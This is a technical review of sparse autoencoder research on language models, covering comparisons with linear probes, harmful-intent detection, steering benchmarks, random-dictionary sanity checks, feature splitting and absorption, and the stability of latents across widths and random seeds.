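In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a headline made the front page. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the layer 20 activations on the last token. As baselines, they trained five standard classifiers on these activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network. For the SAE probes, they passed the same activations through a Gemma Scope dictionary, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those.

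With so many comparisons, some SAE probes would beat the baselines by luck. The researchers therefore simulated a user who picks whichever method does best on validation data, then scored that choice on separate test data. They ran the simulation with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, the user picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than when SAE probes were excluded.

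The researchers expected SAE probes to do better under difficult conditions, where using only a few meaningful latents might keep a probe from fitting noise.

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 | no average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% "yes" | no average gain |
| Wrong labels | up to 50% flipped | no average gain |
| Test text unlike the training text | 8 datasets | often worse |

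In the last two conditions, validation data doesn't predict test performance well, so the study compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE latents can fail on unfamiliar text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.64 on French translations because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all.

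Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baseline also used the whole text, with learned weights to emphasize the tokens that matter. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes this as a recurring pattern in which early gains for SAEs disappeared whenever the team found a stronger baseline.

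The main findings on Gemma Scope also held for Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B. Among eight SAE designs compared on Gemma 2 2B, newer ones performed only slightly better, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. When labelled examples are available, an ordinary probe is the better first choice. Qwen-Scope's toxicity classifier isn't evidence against this, because its developers didn't compare it with a probe.

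### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test on a single concept, whether a user intends harm. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safety training. They also disguised some harmless requests as harmful ones, for instance by asking only how many words a harmful-looking text contained. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and disguises.

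An ordinary linear probe scored a perfect AUROC on familiar data and above 0.999 on new data. No single latent could fit the training set. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed about half of that gap.

Part of the reason is that the dictionaries lose information. When the team trained a linear probe on Gemma Scope's reconstructions instead of the real activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on new data. Fine-tuning the dictionaries reduced the second drop to 0.039, so better training might recover some of this loss. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, which would limit sparse probes even with a perfect dictionary. The dictionaries may also represent misleading cues as clearly as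 real ones. If so, removing the latents for those cues might help, although the team had already removed some such cues from the data.

Sam Marks, a co-author of SAEBench, objected in the discussion of the results that the experiment doesn't test how well SAEs decompose activations. He argued that even if every latent matched a concept perfectly, a sparse probe might generalise no better than an ordinary one. He thought it would be fairer to let people choose the probe's latents based on their understanding of them. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the dictionaries had missed the right concepts.

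Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to Marks's proposal, using a language model instead of a person. OpenAI's o1 ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On two of three datasets, using only the top-ranked latent improved AUROC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were small compared with the probes' drop in performance on that text, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause of the drop.

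### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared ways to detect and steer towards 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. The methods that need training used 144 examples per concept, generated with the help of GPT-4o mini.

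To test steering, they gave the chat models ordinary instructions and had a language model score each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for text that expresses the concept but is nonsense.

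| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its Neuronpedia description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
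| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Much of the weakness in detection came from the latents' descriptions. Choosing latents with labelled examples instead raised detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, though a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well can still steer poorly.

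Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that users should choose latents by what they do to the output. They start from the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction most promotes, calculated much as on a Neuronpedia page. They then run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strengthen the latent heavily. For whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest among the model's predictions, they combine its rank $r$ and probability $p$, where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary:

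$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}.$$

The output score is about 0.8 if strengthening a latent raises its token's probability from almost zero to 0.8, making it the most likely token. A latent for "hair" at layer 22 of one Gemma model scored 0.81, and strengthening it by a suitable amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A latent for "primary" at layer 8 scored almost zero. Strengthening it had no clear effect until, at high strength, the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". High scores were mostly in later layers, where a latent's direction affects the output more directly.

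Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench steering test on the 9B model, leaving out latents with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents, rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
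| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe compares their filtered results with the original study. Their rerun without a filter already scored much higher than the original, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the scoring model is inconsistent. At layer 31, that difference accounts for three quarters of the gain. The filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

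The comparison with other methods is also uneven because the filtered averages cover only concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the other methods' averages cover all the concepts. The result doesn't help someone who wants a concept whose latent failed. Scoring every method on only the concepts that passed would be fairer.

A second reply is that the problem lies more in the latents' descriptions than in the latents themselves. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents with users' topic tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They matched each latent to the tags of the posts on which it fired and kept the 50 best pairs. On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope latents chosen this way came close to LoRA's AxBench score for several forums but scored below prompting. The selection also used the output score, but removing it made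 only a modest difference.

Their method starts with latents and finds topics that fit them. It shows that some latents steer well, but a user usually starts with a topic and may find no good latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research, where a successful intervention helps confirm that a latent's label is correct.

Other ways of choosing latents may also help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best choice for steering, and suggests adding latents that point in a similar direction to a trained probe.

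Well-chosen latents can steer a model about as well as some fine-tuning methods that need little compute, but prompting is still clearly better on AxBench. AxBench and both replies used Gemma Scope, so they can't show how much of the remaining gap is due to that suite. Goodfire chose chat data and narrow dictionaries specifically for steering, so running the same test on its Llama dictionaries would help answer this.

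### What SAEBench's rankings show

Unlike the tests above, SAEBench mainly compares dictionaries with each other rather than with other tools. Karvonen and colleagues trained and published more than 200 dictionaries for it, covering seven designs, widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and L0 from 20 to 1,000. Each dictionary reads the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 8 of Pythia 160M. The researchers also evaluated some Gemma Scope dictionaries.

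The results give several reasons not to choose a dictionary by sparsity and fidelity alone. The original ReLU design had the worst fidelity, but with an L0 above 200 it was the best at detecting a concept with a single latent. Wider dictionaries had better fidelity and automated interpretability in every design. They also had worse feature absorption, though only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs.

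No sparsity level was best for every task. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, and both values Qwen-Scope uses, 50 and 100, fall in that range. Results also depend on the model. Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage in removing a misleading cue from a classifier on Gemma but not on Pythia 160M, although Chanin's audit later cast doubt on that test. A high rank among SAEs doesn't show that a dictionary is useful, because simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

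### Comparison with partly random dictionaries

If these scores measure what a dictionary has learned, they should fall sharply when part of it is random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using dictionaries they trained themselves for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they did the same with the encoder directions. In a third, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

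The table gives explained variance for JumpReLU dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and a causal-editing score for BatchTopK ones. Causal editing replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leaves the language as French.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
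| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

A BatchTopK dictionary with a random decoder scored 0.70 at detecting a concept with a single latent, the same as the fully trained dictionary. One with a random encoder scored 0.65. On automated interpretability, the version kept near its random initialization scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

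The paper's claim that its baselines match trained SAEs depends heavily on the version that can move, and that version is much less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 at the limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose $u$ freely, so 36% of the squared length can be learned. The dictionaries with a fully random encoder or decoder did clearly worse on reconstruction and causal editing, so those two measures do detect learning. Paulo and colleagues had also found a large gap in interpretability between a trained SAE and one with entirely random weights.

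The result for single-latent detection is harder to dismiss. A few of the 73,728 latents are likely to correlate with any concept by chance, so a good score is weak evidence that the dictionary learned the concept.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well while missing most of its features.

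Such failures can depend on how the data is prepared. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied artificial data in which some directions were stretched up to 100 times as much as others. In one experiment, undoing the stretch before training raised the average match between learned and true features from 0.51 to 0.91. In another, where the features already fitted the stretched space, it lowered the match from 0.84 to 0.48. Nobody knows which scaling suits a real model's concepts, so a poor result could come from the choice of scaling. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a final judgment on SAEs.

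### Discovering the unexpected

Smith and colleagues did find one good use for SAEs in their harmful-intent experiment, which was spotting a flaw in the data. While checking which latents best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they noticed one that fired on question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. The corrections also helped the ordinary probe, which performed best.

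Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find flaws in datasets. In a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text, one of the best latents fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent that seemed to detect bad grammar often disagreed with the labels, and many of the labels looked wrong. A majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of 1,000 labels.

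Ordinary probes could have revealed both problems. Logistic regression picked out many of the same mislabelled sentences, and a probe run over 2.8 million tokens of other text turned out to respond to punctuation. The latent was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression on sentences that the language models judged mislabelled.

A dictionary is also more convenient for this work than a probe, because it gives many latents to interpret instead of one direction, often with descriptions already on Neuronpedia. Smith and colleagues point out that the dictionary needn't have been trained for the model under study. Someone preparing data for a large model could check the data with the dictionaries for Gemma 2.

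After these experiments, Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because of the harmful-intent result. SAEs had also done poorly in other groups' tests of probing, steering and removing knowledge from a model, and the list of known faults, such as missing concepts and feature absorption, was growing. The few clear successes seemed narrow or contrived. Smith and colleagues thought that if SAEs were a major advance, good uses should have been easier to find, and they suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

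The team continued to work with SAEs and released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. They still recommended SAEs for exploring puzzling model behaviour and finding misleading patterns in data. They wanted research on why SAEs fail, rather than further small gains in sparsity and fidelity. Their next projects included comparing models and studying models trained to deceive.

Marks sees more promise in using the dictionaries to remove a known cue when nobody has data that isolates it. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions partly from their gender. An investigator can remove the gender latents without examples labelled by gender. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well, which makes the demonstration less impressive. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would often arise, since researchers could collect the missing data instead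 of spending the effort on interpretability.

The evidence for discovery is mostly individual cases, such as these dataset errors and the latents Ferrando and colleagues found for unfamiliar names. They show that a dictionary can suggest useful hypotheses, but not that it does so more often or with less effort than other methods. Marks cautions that in his own work on an auditing game, in which investigators look for a flaw planted in a model, SAEs seemed valuable until searching the training data by meaning proved to be a good alternative.

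## What different widths and random seeds show about the latents

Gemma Scope includes dictionaries with 16,384 and 524,288 latents for the same activations at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They can't both be complete lists of the concepts the model uses. Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a wide enough dictionary might find a model's true features. If so, widening a dictionary should add missing concepts without changing the existing latents, and training runs with different random seeds should learn the same latents, but neither happens consistently.

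### Feature splitting

A wider dictionary often has several specific latents where a narrower one has a single general latent. Researchers call this feature splitting. In Bricken and colleagues' example, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became three in a wider dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Suppose text about algebra has the activation (4, 1) and text about geometry has (4, −1). If a dictionary has only one latent for both, its best direction is (1, 0), a latent for mathematics in general. It reconstructs both activations as (4, 0), with a squared error of 1 for each. A wider dictionary can have one latent along (4, 1) and another along (4, −1). Each token still needs only one active latent and the error falls to zero, but the general latent is gone. Each new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the old one, on a scale where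 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a real example of a split in a 16K Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 0. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect splits automatically, they trained a probe for each letter on one latent, then on two, and so on. If an extra latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. Sparser dictionaries had more splits. A split like this does little harm because a user can find both latents and combine them.

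Latents also fire less often in wider dictionaries. With about 50 active latents per token, the average latent fires on one token in 330 in a 16K Gemma Scope dictionary but only one in 10,500 in a 512K one. Lieberum and colleagues found that most latents on Gemma 2 9B became rarer as width grew, although a small group at every width fired very often.

The rarer latents in a wider dictionary could be fragments of old ones, detectors for concepts that the narrow dictionary missed, or combinations of concepts it already had. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A narrow dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, uses two to represent a blue square. A wider one with nine latents, one for each pairing, uses only one, so the sparsity penalty favours it even though it contains no new information.

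### The Brexit latent

He et al. argue that wider dictionaries do find new concepts. In one example from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, they started with a latent in the 32K Llama Scope dictionary that fires on harmful historical events. They then collected the latents with the most similar decoder directions from that dictionary, the 128K one and a 32K ReLU dictionary. All 36 latents in the cluster concerned wars, pandemics, disasters or similar events. The 128K dictionary had a latent that fired only on Brexit, while the closest match in the narrower dictionaries was a general latent for historical movements.

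To show that the cluster wasn't a coincidence, He and colleagues calculated how similar random directions can be. Among $F$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, the probability that any pair has a cosine similarity above

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{12 \ln F}{D}}$$

is about $2/F$. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so this bound is 0.174 for 32K latents and 0.186 for 128K. In a simulation, the highest similarities were lower still, at 0.09 and 0.10. The lowest similarity in the cluster was 0.28.

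The bound assumes that directions are spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. Real activations vary more along some directions than others, so unrelated latents can be more similar than random vectors. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the latents share a theme. It is less clear that the Brexit latent is new, because it could be a fragment of the latent for historical movements. Adding the Brexit latent to the narrower dictionary and checking whether reconstruction improves would help settle this.

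### Inserting latents into a narrower dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared the eight GPT-2 dictionaries, which range from 768 to 98,304 latents. They added the contribution of a latent from a wider dictionary to a narrower dictionary's reconstruction and measured the change in error.

In the mathematics example, the narrow dictionary reconstructs an algebra token, (4, 1), as (4, 0). Inserting the algebra latent from the wider dictionary adds (4, 1). The result, (8, 1), includes the mathematics component twice, so the squared error rises from 1 to 16. Replacing the general latent with the algebra latent gives exactly (4, 1). If the wider dictionary had instead learned a separate latent with direction (0, 1), inserting it would remove the error without replacing anything. A latent that lowers the error when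 inserted therefore adds information, while one that raises it mostly repeats what the narrow dictionary already has.

Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues instead computed, for each latent in the wider dictionary, the highest cosine similarity with any latent in the narrower one. In GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and those above it tended to raise it. For Gemma Scope's 16K and 32K dictionaries at layer 12 of the 2B model, the threshold was 0.4.

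The two narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries have 768 and 1,536 latents. In the wider one, 657 latents (43%) had no close counterpart in the narrower one, and adding them to the narrower dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of these new latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts have a similarity of only about 0.3. On tokens where it fires, the 768-latent dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, compared with 0.29 higher for the 1,536-latent dictionary. The other new latents showed a similar pattern on average, so the narrower dictionary was missing information.

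Leask and colleagues swapped the remaining latents in groups. They linked latents across the two dictionaries whose similarity was above the threshold, then replaced each linked group from the narrower dictionary with its counterpart from the wider one. By adding the new latents and then making these swaps, they moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. The additions raised L0, and the swaps lowered it on average because the wider dictionary represents similar information with fewer active latents. Some wide-dictionary latents were linked to several narrow ones, which suggests that the wider dictionary sometimes combines latents rather than splitting them.

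### Splitting the latents again

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations more directly by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split one for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

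These parts resembled the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary with 3,072 latents. Replacing the second SAE's directions with the closest ones from an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and retraining the encoder, made its reconstructions only slightly worse. In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o mini read descriptions of a latent's parts and picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

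The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the listed parts don't fully account for a latent like the one for Einstein. The test was also fairly easy, because the wrong answers were random latents. Even a perfect breakdown wouldn't show that GPT-2 itself builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. They conclude that no single dictionary width is likely to provide a canonical set, although they studied only two language models and no very wide dictionaries. They suggest trying several widths for each task. When they used single GPT-2 latents to detect known concepts in eight datasets, the effect of width varied by dataset.

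### Absorption and the first-letter task

Absorption is harder to notice than an ordinary split because the general latent still exists and looks correct in most examples. Chanin and colleagues studied it using the first letter of a word, a concept with a clear right answer. They gave Gemma 2 2B a word and asked for its first letter, then trained linear probes to read the letter from the model's activations on that word. For each letter, they compared the probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to it.

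None of the 16K or 64K Gemma Scope dictionaries performed as well as the probes. In sparser dictionaries, the latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In denser ones, they caught more words but made more false detections. The best average results came at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but results varied too much between letters to recommend a single L0.

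In a 16K dictionary at layer 3, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with "s" but not on "short", which activates latent 1085 instead. Latent 1085's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe for "s" as latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of first-letter information. Switching off latent 1085 affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, switching the latent off had no significant effect. The model therefore had the information that "short" starts with "s", but it was in the latent for the word.

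Sparsity training favors this arrangement because one active latent replaces two, as in the earlier example of "Lily" and female words. Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this for the L1 penalty and reproduced it with artificial data.

Absorption can also be partial. In one artificial example where the general feature varied in strength, its latent fired at 1.00 when the feature appeared alone but at 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. When the general feature was somewhat weaker, its latent did not fire. A user who checks only whether a latent fires would miss the cases where it fires more weakly.

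To measure how often absorption happens, Chanin and colleagues looked for words where the probe identified the first letter correctly but none of the latents for that letter activated. They counted a case only if one other latent, with a direction at least slightly similar to the probe, had a much larger effect on the spelling than any other latent. The absorption rate is these cases as a share of the words the probe classified correctly. It was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, with no obvious pattern by layer. The rate is probably an underestimate because the definition is strict. The method doesn't work after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the first letter to another token.

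### Whether Matryoshka training helps

Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training partly to prevent absorption. In a test on artificial data with general and specific features, Bussmann and colleagues found absorption in an ordinary SAE but not in a Matryoshka SAE of the same size. Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench results on language models also suggest that Matryoshka training reduces absorption.

Some absorption remains, especially in sparse dictionaries. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) measured it in Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents. The paper also tested replacing 30% of the words or word pieces in the training text with "..." so that general and specific concepts would appear together less predictably. In the table, 100 means no absorption.

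| Model | Training text | L0 of 20 | L0 of 40 | L0 of 80 | L0 of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | ordinary | 86.1 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| | masked | 88.5 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ordinary | 90.8 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| | masked | 94.6 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most in the sparsest dictionaries. In the denser Gemma dictionaries, it made little difference or slightly worsened absorption. Raising L0 from 20 to 40 had a larger effect than masking on both models. The sparsest version in a release is therefore a risky choice for a user who needs a latent to catch every case of a concept.

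It is less certain that Matryoshka SAEs find more of a model's true features. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, their latents matched the known features better than the latents of four other designs did, despite poor reconstruction. But in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on different artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs recovered far fewer features than TopK SAEs. The result may depend on how many features the data has and how rare they are.

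### The error that remains as width grows

If a dictionary's reconstruction error came only from missing concepts, a wide enough dictionary would eliminate it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For each dictionary, they fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation $x$. A missing concept still has its own direction in $x$, so a linear prediction should recover much of it. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. As a share of the variance in the activations, the nonlinear part is

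$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx),$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $x$ that the reconstruction and the predicted error explain together.

The linear prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and it explained less for wider dictionaries. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as width grew at a fixed L0. For example, if widening a dictionary cuts total FVU from 0.30 to 0.22 and the nonlinear part stays at 0.15, the linear part has fallen from 0.15 to 0.07. Further widening could remove at most the remaining 0.07. In the other layers tested, the nonlinear part seemed to fall somewhat with width, but there were too few dictionaries for those layers to be sure.

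Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each kind of error from one Gemma Scope dictionary. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing concepts, but the differences are too small to cleanly separate missing concepts from something else. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

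A slower but more accurate method of choosing the active latents reduced total FVU by 3% to 5% but left its nonlinear part almost unchanged. Allowing more active latents (a higher L0) reduced the nonlinear part. Wide and narrow dictionaries reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. If a 16K dictionary reconstructs a passage poorly, a higher L0 may therefore help more than a wider dictionary.

### Agreement between random seeds

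Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether repeating a training run gives the same latents. They trained two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varying only the random starting weights.

The latents have no natural order, so the comparison first has to pair them up. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every latent in one dictionary exactly one partner in the other and makes the average similarity as high as possible. Take two latents from each run with these cosine similarities:

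| | Run B, latent 1 | Run B, latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, latent 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Run A, latent 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both latents in run A are closest to latent 1 in run B (B1). The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 because this gives a total similarity of 1.65, while pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives only 1.00.

Paulo and Belrose matched the latents twice, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same match both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this standard. For dictionaries with 131,072 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

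They then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia, making nine in total. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly with each added seed, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so combining a few runs is unlikely to produce a complete list of latents.

Dictionaries agreed more when trained for longer, and less when they had more latents or a higher K. ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Absorption probably isn't the main cause of disagreement, because a higher K usually reduces absorption, but here it also reduced agreement.

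These effects help explain why Leask and colleagues found far more agreement in GPT-2, where 94% of latents had a close match in another dictionary of the same width. They used ReLU SAEs, many of them narrower, and compared only decoder directions.

Latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but some unmatched latents were easy to interpret too. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 on detection, although the latent it was paired with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated description. A single run can therefore miss a pattern that appears in another.

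Requiring a one-to-one match could exaggerate the difference between runs, since one run might use several latents for a concept that another represents with one. But Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of matching latents when they let several latents have the same partner. Still, neither method detects when a group of latents in one run covers the same concepts as a group in the other but divides them differently. Two dictionaries could therefore capture more of the same concepts than comparing their individual latents suggests.

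### Seeds in the Gemma releases and attempts to raise stability

Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Two Gemma Scope dictionaries with the same site and width but different sparsity penalties therefore probably began with identical weights. A latent that appears in both might not appear in a run with a different seed, so agreement between the two dictionaries is weaker evidence than it seems. The same problem may affect studies that match Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers.

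Gemma Scope 2 includes several seeds for some dictionaries, but there seems to be no published comparison of them yet. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies the instability of sets of latents using 16K and 256K Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries at all available sparsity levels, but it lists the dictionaries by model, width and sparsity, not by seed. Matryoshka training may not solve this instability. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that different runs or sparsity levels will produce the same ones.

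In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tried to make runs more consistent by tying each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction. In ordinary SAEs, the dot product of the two is close to 1 for many latents and close to 0 for many others. Latents with a higher dot product were more likely to reappear in a second dictionary (correlation 0.65) and slightly easier to interpret (correlation 0.32).

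Their method forces the dot product to be exactly 1. For a decoder direction $d$ and a freely trained vector $a$, the encoder direction is

$$e = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d.$$

If $d$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $a$ is (1, 0), their dot product is 0.6. The formula adds 0.4 times $d$, which makes $e$ equal to (1.24, 0.32), and the dot product of $e$ and $d$ is 1.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, TopK dictionaries trained this way had decoder directions that were more similar across seeds than those of ordinary TopK dictionaries throughout training. The constraint also nearly eliminated dead latents in the SAEs tested. But most of the experiments used only 50 million training tokens, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training raises agreement even without the constraint. The advantage could therefore be smaller in dictionaries trained on billions of tokens, like those in the large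 releases.

Shared starting points can also make a method look more stable than it is. Brzozowski and Chung argue that archetypal SAEs, an earlier proposal for making dictionaries more consistent, owe their reported stability to runs that start from the same clusters of data.

### What one dictionary can support

A researcher with one released dictionary can report what a latent fires on and what happens when they strengthen or suppress it. Anyone with the same file can check those results, whatever another training run would have found. The researcher can't conclude that the latent is the model's own unit for the concept, or that the model lacks any concept that has no latent in the dictionary. They also can't conclude that a concept is absent from a text because its latent doesn't fire, since another latent may have absorbed it.

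Comparing the latent with a second dictionary for the same model, layer and site is a cheap way to test a broader claim:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and every decoder direction in a dictionary with another seed or width. For a 128K dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, this takes about 300 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.
2. Do the same for a few hundred random latents from the original dictionary, to see what a typical best match looks like. A fixed cutoff is risky, because the useful threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope.
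3. Run the latent and its best match on the same new text and compare where they fire.
4. If no single latent matches, train a probe on a few of the closest ones to predict when the original fires. Success suggests that the second dictionary splits the concept differently.
5. Repeat any steering experiment with the matching latent or group.

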